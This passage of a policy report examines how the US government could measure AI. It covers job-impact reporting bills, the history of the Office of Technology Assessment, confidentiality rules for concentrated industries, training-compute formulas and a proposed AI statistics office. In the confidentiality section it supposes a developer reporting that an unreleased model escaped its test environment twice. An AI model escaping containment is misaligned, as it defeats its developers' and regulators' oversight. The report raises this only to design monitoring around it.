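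The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would avoid this problem by requiring companies to answer. They would report how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace, substantially because of AI. They would have 30 days after each quarter to report, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), and BLS would publish the results.

But requiring companies to answer the question doesn't make it easier to answer. A company that overhired might blame AI for its layoffs, while one worried about its reputation might blame the economy. The bill would also require BLS to publish the underlying data, which could conflict with the confidentiality the agency normally promises respondents.

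All four bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### What these statistics leave out

For jobs and business adoption, extending existing surveys is clearly better than starting a new office. Adding a few questions to a survey the Census Bureau already runs costs little, and no new body could soon match that survey's sample of 1.2 million employers. The Great American AI Act draft takes the same view.

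The approach depends on the health of those agencies. Staff losses at BLS, and the political attacks that followed its jobs reports, would also affect any AI question it asked. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on privacy methods has indefinitely delayed the Census Bureau's one-year results from the American Community Survey, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026). If the order also leads the bureau to withhold more figures, AI data could be badly affected, since about 28% of the state-level figures in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey are already withheld for confidentiality.

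A larger gap is that these surveys measure AI's customers much better than its developers. The Census survey counts a frontier developer like any other business that uses AI, and the developer's answer wouldn't change if its next model could break into computer networks that the last one could not. None of these surveys measures training compute, though BEA's account may eventually include spending on the chips that supply it.

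Unreleased models are the hardest to measure. They have no customers, so they don't appear in adoption figures, payment records or the usage data that Goldschlag wants companies to share. Their cost may appear in GDP as research spending, combined with spending on everything else the company is developing. A developer could use such a model to do much of its own research for months, and official statistics would show only a large research budget.

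The National Science Foundation's survey of business research is probably the best way to narrow this gap. The survey has covered AI spending before and could include a separate question about the computing power that companies use to develop models. Because there are so few frontier developers, however, the foundation could probably publish only a national total.

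## The Office of Technology Assessment and what Congress lost

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology for more than twenty years, until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. It studied the likely effects of new technologies and the policies Congress could adopt in response, and produced about 750 reports and papers. OTA mostly analysed figures that other bodies had collected and had no survey programme like EIA's, so it is a better model for explaining AI to lawmakers than for counting AI chips.

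### A board split evenly between the parties

Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972, when many members felt that executive agencies knew far more about technology than Congress did. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Representative Chuck Mosher, who complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Those agencies proposed most of the new technology programmes and supplied the witnesses who vouched for them.

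The act put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The director also sat on the board, without a vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director early, but neither party could do this alone. An advisory council consisted of ten outside experts and the heads of the Congressional Research Service and GAO, Congress's auditor.

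OTA could demand statistics and other information from executive agencies, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. Because a dozen politicians had to vote on them, these subpoenas were suited to disputes over particular documents and would be a clumsy way to collect the same figures from a whole industry every quarter. The act also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it could not have tested AI models itself the way CAISI does.

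### How OTA carried out a study

A typical assessment had five steps:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board.
2. The board screened the request, partly to avoid repeating work done elsewhere.
3. OTA's staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, and hired contractors to write background papers.
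4. The staff drafted the report and sent it to outside reviewers.
5. The board checked that the staff had followed the procedures. The report then went to the committee and usually to the public, and the staff briefed members and testified.

OTA's study of factory automation, for example, began with a workshop on robots in 1981 and led to a background paper in 1982, a technical memorandum in 1983 and the full report, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, in April 1984. OTA concluded that robots and computer-controlled machines were unlikely to cause a large rise in national unemployment in the near term, but could do serious harm in regions that depended on manufacturing. It set out options for Congress, ranging from leaving automation to the market to combining support for the technology with training for workers. OTA relied largely on BLS for its figures on occupations.

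OTA normally left the choice between options to Congress, while National Academies reports usually recommend a course of action. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, later argued that OTA's approach was more useful to members, many of whom don't want to be told what to do.

A full study usually took 18 months to two years, so a committee chair who asked for one at the start of a two-year Congress might not receive it until that Congress was ending. The cost of individual studies is less clear. OTA published 51 reports in 1994, according to *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) in FYI, AIP's science-policy newsletter. Its budget of about $22 million works out to an average of roughly $430,000 a report, but a full assessment must have cost more than a short background paper.

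### The arguments for closing it

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and planned to cut $200 million from Congress's budget of about $2.4 billion. Senator Pete Domenici said in the Senate on 20 July that Congress should set an example by cutting its own spending first. OTA's appropriation for that year was $21.3 million, before a late cut of $650,000. Closing the agency would provide about a tenth of the planned savings and was easier to explain to voters than a series of small cuts.

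Accounts of OTA's final size range from just over 140 staff to more than 200. Congress had capped its employees at 143, and the higher figures probably include contractors.

Some Democrats also wanted OTA closed. Harry Reid, who had chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded it, called it "a luxury" and said Congress could no longer keep three Cadillacs in its garage. He compared the 50 major reports OTA had produced the previous year with the Congressional Research Service's 11,000. The comparison is weak because many of the service's products are quick answers to members' questions, while an OTA assessment could run to several hundred pages.

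The complaint about slowness was fairer. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. OTA tried to compensate with briefings, short papers and testimony, and its staff appeared before committees 38 times in 1994. Long studies could also prepare staff to answer questions quickly. Senator John Glenn recalled that OTA's staff, who had spent years studying weapons of mass destruction, responded promptly to questions from Congress after the nerve gas attack in Tokyo in March 1995.

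The main argument for closing OTA in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's "invaluable service" but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, replied that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% of GAO's, and that GAO relied on OTA for technical analysis. Later events support Grassley. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until November 2002, and the Congressional Research Service broke up its science policy division in 1999 and moved most of the analysts to other units.

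The most serious accusation was political bias. In 1984 OTA published a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, which doubted that lasers and similar weapons in space could shield the country from missiles, as President Reagan hoped. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit Reagan's missile defence programme. Experts from the programme's office and Los Alamos National Laboratory also questioned the paper's accuracy. Three outside reviewers advised OTA not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. When the programme ended in 1993, the government had not deployed any such weapons. This suggests Carter's scepticism was reasonable, though it can't show whether the staff were even-handed.

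It is unclear how much this old quarrel mattered in 1995. Connie Mack, the Republican who led the effort to close OTA in the Senate, said he had no complaint about the quality of its work. Granger Morgan, an engineer and former OTA staff member, wrote that year that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to cut spending. Thirty years later, in an interview for *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), Morgan put more weight on the missile defence work. Both explanations could be true, since an agency that has annoyed a party's leaders is an obvious candidate for cuts.

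### The super collider and the limits of working on request

Mack and Reid also criticized OTA for never publishing a report on the superconducting super collider, an enormous and very expensive particle accelerator that Congress argued over for years and cancelled in 1993. This criticism should worry anyone designing a similar office.

Senator Ernest Hollings said in his closing speech that OTA had to wait for committees to ask, and that the relevant chairmen already supported the collider and "did not want that study". Hollings meant this as a defence of OTA, but it is also a serious criticism of its design. OTA's board or director could legally have started a study without the chairmen, but they would have been opposing some of the most powerful people in Congress, who also helped decide OTA's budget.

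A statistical agency with a fixed publication schedule is less exposed to this problem. EIA publishes its crude oil figure every Wednesday, whether or not senators want it.

### What its defenders said it saved

OTA's supporters argued it paid for itself. Grassley said its study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers had saved $368 million, which would cover OTA's budget for about 17 years. He also credited OTA with helping to save $60 billion on synthetic fuels. It had testified that a proposed $80 billion was too much, and Congress eventually provided $20 billion. Hollings said OTA's work had led to the government's auctions of radio frequencies, which had raised $12 billion.

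The Social Security figure is the most believable because OTA had examined a specific purchase, but Grassley did not explain how anyone had calculated the saving. The other two claims give OTA too much credit. Falling oil prices made synthetic fuels unattractive in the 1980s, and economists had been proposing auctions of radio frequencies since the 1950s.

### The votes

OTA nearly survived. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would have cut its budget to $15 million and moved it into the Library of Congress.

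| Date in 1995 | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House: adopt Houghton's cheaper version of a plan to keep OTA | 228 | 201 |
| 21 June | House: add that plan to the spending bill | 213 | 214 |
| 22 June | House: the same question again | 220 | 204 |
| 20 July | Senate: set aside a similar $15 million plan | 54 | 45 |

The House voted again because Democrats complained that its leaders had closed the first vote while two Democratic members were still trying to vote. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), from AIP's FYI, describes the uproar that followed. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and OTA won the second vote the next day. The Congressional Research Service's history mistakenly says that Houghton's amendment failed.

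The rescue plans had to take money from elsewhere in Congress's budget, which gave supporters of other agencies a reason to vote against them. The House plan took $16.5 million from the Library of Congress. Packard warned that the Library would have to stop a quarter of the cataloguing for its new holdings, and told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed the plan, according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). The Senate plan spared the Library but took about $7 million from GAO, which was already losing a quarter of its budget over two years.

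The Senate rejected the House's version (AIP's FYI, *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA*, 1995), so the two chambers had different bills. Negotiators from both met on 27 July and agreed to close OTA (AIP's FYI, *Recent Developments and Updates*, 1995). They provided $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown.

OTA's bipartisan board did little to save it. The House never formally appointed its six members of the board that year, so only the senators were serving when the agency most needed defenders. OTA closed on 29 September, the day after Houghton (1995) paid tribute to its staff in *In Memoriam*. President Clinton vetoed the spending bill the following week for reasons unrelated to OTA, then signed an identical one in November.

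Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could restart OTA by funding it and appointing a new board, without passing another law to establish it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that advises on government procedure, is a precedent. It also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. But OTA can't hire anyone until Congress funds it, and it has had no staff for over thirty years.

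### Whether Congress now depends on outsiders

OTA depended heavily on outsiders, so its supporters are only partly right when they say, as they often do, that its closure left Congress reliant on lobbyists and other outsiders for technical advice. Contractors wrote much of OTA's background material, and academics and company experts, many of them unpaid, sat on its panels. But OTA's own staff chose these people, compared their views and wrote the final report. A member of Congress who hears from the same experts separately has to do that work alone or leave it to an assistant.

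GAO, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, has taken over part of OTA's role. It began with a pilot project on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. From 2002 to April 2020 it published only 16 technology assessments, less than one a year. In 2019 it set up a larger unit, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. By September 2025 the unit had published close to 40 assessments, or about six a year. It also publishes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents, and reports on emerging technologies.

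GAO's assessments are limited by the same shortage of data as everyone else's. When GAO examined the environmental effects of generative AI in April 2025, it found that developers disclosed too little about their energy and water use for reliable estimates. More analysts would not have solved this problem, because someone has to collect the data before anyone can analyze it.

Congress's capacity shrank in other ways. The number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to a 2019 study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration. GAO and the Congressional Research Service also had fewer staff than 35 years earlier. Congress turned more to the National Academies after OTA closed, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level.

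Fellowships fill some of the gap. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since the 1970s, usually for about a year. These fellows can be very useful, but they leave just as they have learned how Congress works. The source of funding can also be awkward. *Politico* reported in 2023 that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows in Congress.

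At three prominent Senate hearings on AI, two in 2023 and one in May 2025, seven of the ten witnesses worked for technology companies. The 2025 witnesses were all executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Three hearings are a small sample, and Congress would want to question these people even if OTA still existed. But when it did, a committee could also have called an OTA expert who had spent two years on the subject.

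Some people think the existing arrangements are good enough. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told Duffany that GAO could meet "almost any congressional S&T [science and technology] need". According to a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Congress is one of the most advised bodies in the world, and its main difficulty is absorbing the advice it already receives. If so, reviving OTA might only produce more unread reports.

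Daniel Schuman, who has studied OTA and heads the American Governance Institute, disagrees and calls the current state of technology assessment in Congress poor. He wants a separate office with its own budget line, because technology assessment at GAO has to compete with the agency's main job, auditing. He cites the House's 2025 proposal to cut GAO's budget by about half, which GAO's head warned would force him to stop all technical assistance and curtail investment in science and technology. Congress eventually kept GAO's funding about level for 2026, but the technology assessment unit had come close to losing much of its work in a dispute that had little to do with technology.

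Schuman is probably right about the risk, though OTA's separate budget line also made it easy to remove. The claim that Congress depends on outsiders was largely correct for about twenty years after OTA closed. It is less accurate now that GAO's unit publishes regularly, but the unit still produces far fewer long studies than OTA did.

### Why the Congressional Budget Office survived

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, two years after OTA. Like OTA, CBO advises both parties, and it has often given them unwelcome news. Yet the bill that closed OTA gave CBO more money.

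On 22 June 1995, the House voted only narrowly to save OTA, then immediately voted 260–159 to add $1.1 million to CBO's budget. Most of the objections were to taking the money from a folklore archive in the Library of Congress. Vic Fazio, the Democrat who led the opposition to the amendment, thought CBO needed even more. The Senate's bill raised CBO's budget by $2.6 million.

CBO needed the money because the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, passed that spring, required it to estimate what each bill would cost state and local governments. If the cost reached $50 million, any member could raise an objection that might block the bill. CBO was already estimating the effect of most bills on the federal budget. Congress needed CBO in order to follow its own rules, but it could carry on without OTA, although with less information.

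A fixed role in lawmaking therefore seems to have been an important protection, though CBO had other advantages. The new majority had promised to balance the budget and needed a trusted scorekeeper to show its plans would work. It had also just chosen CBO's new director. And CBO delivers its estimates while Congress is still considering a bill, whereas OTA's reports often came too late.

GAO's experience suggests that an agency can survive without this kind of role if it is large enough to absorb a cut. GAO had a budget of $449 million and negotiated a 25% reduction over two years. OTA's director also offered to accept less money, but OTA was so small that it had little to bargain with.

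A fixed role also does not guarantee that an agency will keep its influence or its staff. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline that treated extending expiring tax cuts as free, although CBO's usual method put the cost in the trillions. EIA lost a third of its staff even though its projections have a legal role in a renewable fuel programme.

Congress could have given OTA a role like CBO's, for example by requiring an OTA assessment before it approved any science project above a certain cost. OTA would then have had to report on the super collider, even if the chairmen did not want it to. But it would also have faced more pressure over its conclusions, because people with a stake in a project worth billions of dollars are determined to fight a report that can delay it.

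### Attempts to bring it back

Members of Congress have tried many times to restore OTA or create something similar:

- In 2004 the House rejected a plan by Rush Holt, a Democrat and physicist, by 115 votes to 252, according to SpaceRef's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). It would have given GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre.
- In 2017 the House voted 236–191 against reviving OTA. It refused again in 2018, by 217 to 195, although the proposal was for only $2.5 million (Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018)).
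- In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out.
- In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million for fiscal 2026. They did not get it.

Support for a separate bill to modernise OTA has faded. The bill had 51 House co-sponsors in 2019, 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after. Only one of the original 51 was a Republican. The National Academy of Public Administration's study did not recommend reviving OTA, partly because Congress had declined to do so for almost 25 years. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, said this raised a serious question about whether Congress would keep supporting a revived office.

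Two July 2026 drafts from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology avoid the old name and build on existing agencies. Congress set up the commission to advise it on the security implications of biotechnology, but both drafts would also cover AI.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's technology unit into law. The unit now rests mostly on instructions that accompany spending bills. The draft would give the unit's staff "complete research independence" and require a separate item for the unit in GAO's budget request. Any member of Congress could ask the unit for help, whereas OTA took requests for full assessments only from committee chairs and its own leadership. The unit's director could also start work without a request, which might prevent a repeat of OTA's silence on the super collider.

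The draft authorises $13.4 million a year for ten years. That is about 40% of OTA's last budget in 2019 dollars, and a smaller share in today's dollars. The commission's summary says the bill would appropriate this sum, but the text only authorises it.

The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor with a small office. The advisor would come from either GAO's technology unit or the Congressional Research Service, and the deputy from the other. They would explain technical subjects to members, help committees recruit experts and hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. The briefings could easily make Congress more dependent on companies' views unless the office also invited critics of those companies.

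The adviser would serve a renewable five-year term, but either chamber could end it early by passing a resolution, so a new House majority could dismiss the adviser on its own. OTA's director was better protected because the evenly divided board could act only with votes from both parties.

The president could not dismiss the head of an office under Congress, which avoids the problem created by *Trump v. Slaughter*. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress could let the office study and publish whatever it liked, but probably could not give it EIA's power to order companies to file reports, and neither draft tries to. The adviser could demand information from executive agencies but would have to rely on companies to volunteer anything those agencies had not collected.

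## What changes when the subject is AI

EIA can ask dozens of companies how much crude oil they bought, and they will all answer in barrels. An AI office would have about five important respondents, and some of the things it would most want to measure have no agreed unit. Its subject would also change within months, its best potential recruits could earn far more elsewhere, and many of the most important models are foreign or have never gone on sale.

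### Publishing totals for about five companies

When only a few companies contribute to a total, one of them can use it to work out what a rival reported. Many statistical agencies guard against this with the p-percent rule. They withhold a total if what remains after removing the two largest contributors is less than p percent of the largest:

withhold if (total − largest − second largest) < (p ÷ 100) × largest

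Suppose p is 10, and three companies account for 55%, 40% and 5% of the country's training compute. Removing the two largest leaves 5%, which is less than 10% of the largest share (5.5%), so the agency withholds the total. If five companies have shares of 50%, 30%, 10%, 6% and 4%, the remainder is 20%, well above the threshold of 5%, so the agency can publish.

The second-largest company matters because it can best estimate the leader's figure. In the first case, it subtracts its own 40 from the total of 100 and learns that the leader has at most 60, only 9% above the true figure. In the second case, it subtracts 30 and gets an upper limit of 70, which is 40% too high. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, an online handbook for statistical offices, says that agencies must keep p secret. If the second-largest company knew that p was 10, it could lower its upper limit for the leader from 70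 to about 64.

A national total for training compute could therefore pass the test in some quarters but fail in others, when one developer might do most of the training. With shares of 88, 5, 3, 2 and 2, the remainder is 7 and the limit is 8.8, so the office would have to withhold the figure. The gap would itself suggest that a developer had started an enormous training run. Publishing combined totals for the past four quarters would make withholding less likely.

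Cloud companies are also a problem, because one that rents chips to several developers may know how much compute each of them uses. In the five-company example, a cloud company serving the second, third and fourth developers could subtract their combined 46 from the total and conclude that the leader's figure is at most 54, only 8% above the true value. The handbook has a stricter version of the rule for such cases, and this total would fail it.

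An AI monitoring office would more often have to withhold breakdowns by region or type of chip. An agency that withholds one figure usually has to withhold others too, or readers could find it by subtraction. In one example from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, an agency has to withhold nine of a table's 16 entries to protect six sensitive ones. EIA suspended three surveys in 2022, partly because mergers had forced it to withhold state figures more and more often, according to its *Supporting Statement for Petroleum Marketing Program* (2024).

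So an AI office might collect excellent data and publish very little of it. Agencies that cover other concentrated industries have found several imperfect ways to publish more.

A company can sign a waiver that lets the agency publish a figure that might expose it. In the three-company example, only the leader needs to sign, because the leader's best guess about the second company would be 12.5% too high. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, describing practice in 2005, reports that the Agriculture Department's statisticians used waivers for some crop and livestock estimates. Every company at risk of exposure had to agree, could withdraw at any time, and had to renew its consent every five years. Under the same terms, an AI developer could withdraw just as its compute jumped, when the figure would be most interesting.

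Delaying publication, as Canada's old rules for oil data did, would also help. But the CIPSEA confidentiality pledge has no expiry date, so companies would have to agree in advance to later publication, or Congress would have to set a time limit by law. Old figures would still be useful for checking forecasts, but not for noticing a sudden change.

An index number shows growth without revealing the level. The office could set compute in the first quarter of 2027 at 100 and report 260 a year later. This protection is limited, because anyone with a good estimate of the level in one quarter could calculate it for every other quarter. BLS applied a concentration rule to its Producer Price Index even though it is an index, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology.

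Ranges may suit AI better than any of these. If the EIA reported only that oil stocks were between 350 and 450 million barrels, traders would learn almost nothing, because stocks change by a few percent at a time. Training compute can multiply within a year, so even a wide range would show the trend. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Department of Commerce order that bans random noise, also requires the Census Bureau and BEA to try ranges, among other methods, before withholding a figure. According to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick 2026), Census officials think the order still permits some random methods, such as publishing from a random subsample. Subsampling would be useless with only five companies to sample from.

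Finally, an agency can decline to promise this protection, as EIA does for its weekly oil tables. EIA announces such a policy publicly and invites comments before adopting it. It even publishes each company's crude oil imports every month. An AI office could do the same for a few facts that companies can tolerate making public.

### Counting chips and measuring capabilities

A barrel of oil is 42 gallons whatever the year or company, but an AI model's score depends on the test. A test also becomes uninformative once most models do well on it. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the biggest version of GPT-3 got about 44% right in 2020. GPT-4 got about 86% in 2023, which left later models little room to show improvement.

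The table sorts the main quantities by whether an office could count them now or would first need better methods of evaluation.

| Quantity | Ready to count? | Unit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Chips of each type | A new chip does more work than an old one |
| Electricity | Yes | Kilowatt-hours | Separating AI from other computing |
| Spending | Yes | Dollars | Agreeing on what counts as AI |
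| Training compute | Yes | Operations | Deciding which runs and experiments to include |
| General capability | Needs evaluation science | None agreed | Tests saturate |
| Dangerous skills, such as hacking | Needs evaluation science | None agreed | Results depend on the tools and effort that testers use |
| Automation of AI research | Needs evaluation science | None agreed | Code written by AI is easy to count, but its value is not |
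| Strength of safeguards | Needs evaluation science | None agreed | People keep finding new ways past them |

Training compute is the least familiar of the countable quantities, but developers can calculate it from their own records:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × running time

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that, so the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The office would have to decide whether the reported total should also include failed runs, small experiments, and the operations one model uses to write training material for another. Otherwise, two honest companies could report very different totals for similar work.

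People worried about dangerous AI may object that everything the office could count is an input. This is a serious limitation, because developers keep finding more efficient methods and can build a better model with the same compute. A large rise in compute could warn officials months before a new model was ready, but a flat figure would not show that models had stopped becoming more dangerous.

Capability figures would have to start as experimental statistics. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that evaluation methods are still maturing. They think a finding should apply only to the version and setting that evaluators examined, and that an updated model needs another assessment. An annual average of such findings would hide many of the important differences between versions and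 settings.

The National Center for Education Statistics keeps some of its test questions for schoolchildren secret and reuses them, so it can compare results from different years. An AI office could similarly run the same group of models on an old test and its replacement before retiring the old one. It could then say whether progress had sped up or slowed down, but not that one model was twice as capable as another. It would also need to keep the questions secret, because a developer could train a model on any that leaked. That secrecy would make the office's results harder for outsiders to check than a jobs figure.

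### Surveys slower than the models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. An office that started drafting a survey about GPT-5 on the day it came out would probably still have been waiting for Paperwork Reduction Act clearance when GPT-5.2 was released. EIA's data centre survey will take even longer, about two years.

Surveys should be designed around the size of training runs rather than around particular models. A standing form could cover every run above a certain size, with a report due 30 days after the run starts. The office would then need clearance only once every three years, however many models came out. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2026) bundles seven weekly, eight monthly and two annual petroleum surveys, including a new standby survey, into one request. An AI office could similarly bundle its quarterly survey with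 the form for large runs and a standby form for emergencies.

A size threshold for AI developers would go out of date much faster than one for oil companies. One of EIA's monthly forms covers companies that import more than 500,000 barrels of foreign crude in a month, and a threshold like this can work for years. A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations might cover five AI developers in 2027 and fifty by 2029. The office could instead survey the largest developers that together account for about 90% of the total, as EIA does for its weekly oil figures.

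Emergency clearance would be faster, but it is best kept for real emergencies because it lasts at most 180 days and invites legal challenges like the one that stopped EIA's cryptocurrency survey.

Statistical agencies can collect some data without questionnaires. The main example in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) is Britain's statistical office, which receives regular totals from payment companies. Cloud companies could send an AI office similar totals for the computing they sell. A 2017 law also lets Britain's statisticians compel businesses to provide data, a power that would matter if a large cloud company refused.

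### Staff pay and technical access

EIA's staff earned an average of $150,512 in 2024. AI companies pay far more, so an AI office would struggle to hire the people who understand frontier training best.

An AI monitoring office would not need many people to count chips and compute. EIA ran its six petroleum marketing surveys with eight federal employees and 15 contractors, and most of the work was drafting questions, chasing replies and checking numbers. An AI office would need the same kinds of people, plus a few specialists who could tell when a developer's answer was implausible.

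Those specialists could compare a developer's reported compute with its electricity use. If each chip in the 90-day run described above drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would use about 300 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that reported a tenth of its real compute would have trouble explaining that much electricity. But the legal provision for sharing confidential business data among statistical agencies covers only the Census Bureau, BEA and BLS. Congress would probably have to add EIA and the AI office before they could compare company records.

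Testing AI capabilities from outside the companies is much harder. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely control what evaluators examine and publish, and have sometimes given them very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees', but disputes over publishing the findings soon followed. A statistical office could leave the testing to CAISI and publish the results itself. It would then need only a small technical staff, and the commerce secretary could not suppress an embarrassing score. CAISI would have to let another office decide when to release its work.

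### Foreign developers and unreleased models

An American office could not order a Chinese developer to report its training compute, so critics could fairly say the office's totals would miss some of what national security officials most want to know.

EIA faces the same limit with foreign oil, and it deals with this partly by asking American importers how much crude they bought, what it cost and which country it came from. An AI office could ask American cloud companies how much computing they sell to foreign developers, and chipmakers how many chips they export to each country. It could also ask which foreign models American companies host. Stein and colleagues warn that usage is difficult to track once a developer releases a model's weights, because people can run the model on their own hardware. The figures would therefore cover only the large hosts.

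None of this would reveal how many chips a Chinese company had bought from Huawei. The office would have to estimate that number, and it should publish such estimates separately, with wide ranges, so that nobody mistakes them for counts. It could also exchange totals with friendly governments. American law already lets the energy secretary send oil data to the International Energy Agency, with limits on identifying companies.

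Unreleased models in the United States are easier for the office to monitor if it asks about computing instead of products. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan covered only systems that a customer could buy, so it would have missed a model that a developer kept for its own researchers. A reporting form for large training runs would cover that model before the developer decided whether to sell it. The office could also ask what share of its computing each developer uses to run AI for its own research. If that share rose from 5% to 40% in a year, AI would probably be doing much more of the company's research, even if the company had released no new model.

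A developer might split one large run into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold. This would hide the project's size but not the developer's overall growth, because quarterly totals would still include all the runs.

### Confidential answers that reveal a danger

Suppose a developer tells the office that an unreleased model has twice escaped from its test environment. If the office collected this answer under a CIPSEA pledge, its staff could not tell CAISI or the White House which company was involved unless the company consented. An official who did so without consent could go to prison. The developer might have answered honestly only because of the pledge, but the pledge would also stop the government from acting on the answer.

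It is hard to say how much more honest the confidentiality pledge makes people. EIA has one piece of evidence, from June 2004, when its interviewers read a new confidentiality notice to petrol stations over the telephone and the response rate fell that week from 98% to 88%. The notice made the calls longer, so impatience is a better explanation than distrust. The response rate in the diesel survey did not change. These stations were reporting prices that anyone could read from the road. A frontier AI developer has far more to hide, so the pledge would probably matter more to it.

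Confidentiality also has dangers. Stein and colleagues note that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety when governments have promised companies full confidentiality for safety monitoring.

Separate forms would be better than an exception to the confidentiality pledge for imminent danger. With an exception, an official would have to decide what counted as imminent, and companies would answer every question knowing that the official might disclose their answers. EIA already uses separate forms in its petroleum marketing programme, where three surveys carry the pledge and three warn companies that law enforcers may see their answers. An AI office could collect data on compute and spending under the pledge, while a different body received compulsory reports of dangerous incidents.

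Both bodies would deal with the same five companies, which might doubt that the information stayed separate. Different staff and computer systems would help. If the statisticians came across a dangerous incident, they could still tell the company that it appeared to have a legal duty to report the incident elsewhere. A company that ignored them would be breaking the incident law.

This arrangement depends on an incident law that Congress has not yet passed. If the statistical office opened first, the government could hold evidence of a serious danger but be forbidden to use it. The law should come before the office, or at least at the same time. Until the law exists, the office should avoid asking about dangerous incidents.

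An AI office could still publish some warnings without naming anyone. BEA does not treat counts of companies as sensitive, so the office might report that two of its respondents had stopped a training run for safety reasons. But if all five companies answered yes, the count would reveal each one's answer.

### A minimum design

A first version could leave business adoption to the Census Bureau and publish six series:

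| Series | How often | Who supplies the data | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Quarterly | Largest developers and cloud companies | Four-quarter total, as a range |
| AI chips in use | Twice a year | Chipmakers and owners of large sites | National totals by type |
| Data centre electricity | Yearly | Sites in EIA's new survey | EIA's totals, with AI separate if possible |
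| AI spending | Yearly | Companies in existing business surveys | Total for chips, buildings and research |
| Computing for developers' own AI research | Quarterly | Largest developers | Share of their total computing, as a range |
| Capabilities | After major releases | CAISI's tests | Experimental scores for named models |

The fifth series is the least conventional and perhaps the most useful, because it would give some sign of progress that never reaches the market. Only the first, second and fifth series need new surveys of companies.

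Reports to an AI monitoring office would not take companies much time. EIA estimates that 38 oil companies together spend about 2,800 hours a year on its monthly form for foreign crude. If ten AI companies each spent 40 hours a quarter on their reports, the total would be 1,600 hours a year.

The office could borrow most of its legal powers and protections:

| Clause | Borrowed from | Change needed for AI |
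|---|---|---|
| Publish without another official's approval | EIA | Protect the choice of methods as well |
| Companies must answer, and courts can enforce this | EIA | Name chips, compute and spending, which energy law does not fully cover |
| Use company answers only for statistics | EIA's CIPSEA surveys | Let old totals come out after three years |
| Ask for waivers that last five years | Agriculture Department's statisticians | Seek them before the first release |
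| Share business data with other statistical agencies | Census Bureau, BEA and BLS | Add EIA and the AI office |
| Fix release dates in advance | BLS | Put the rule in a statute |

The list leaves out removal protection because courts would probably strike it down for an office that can compel answers, and the power to compel answers seems more valuable.

EIA's budget, including contractors and computers, came to about $364,000 per post in 2024, and its 2026 request came to about $549,000 per post. At those rates, an AI office with 40 posts, slightly fewer than the Bureau of Transportation Statistics has, would cost roughly $14.6 million to $22 million a year. Paying ten specialists $250,000 each above EIA's average salary would add $2.5 million.

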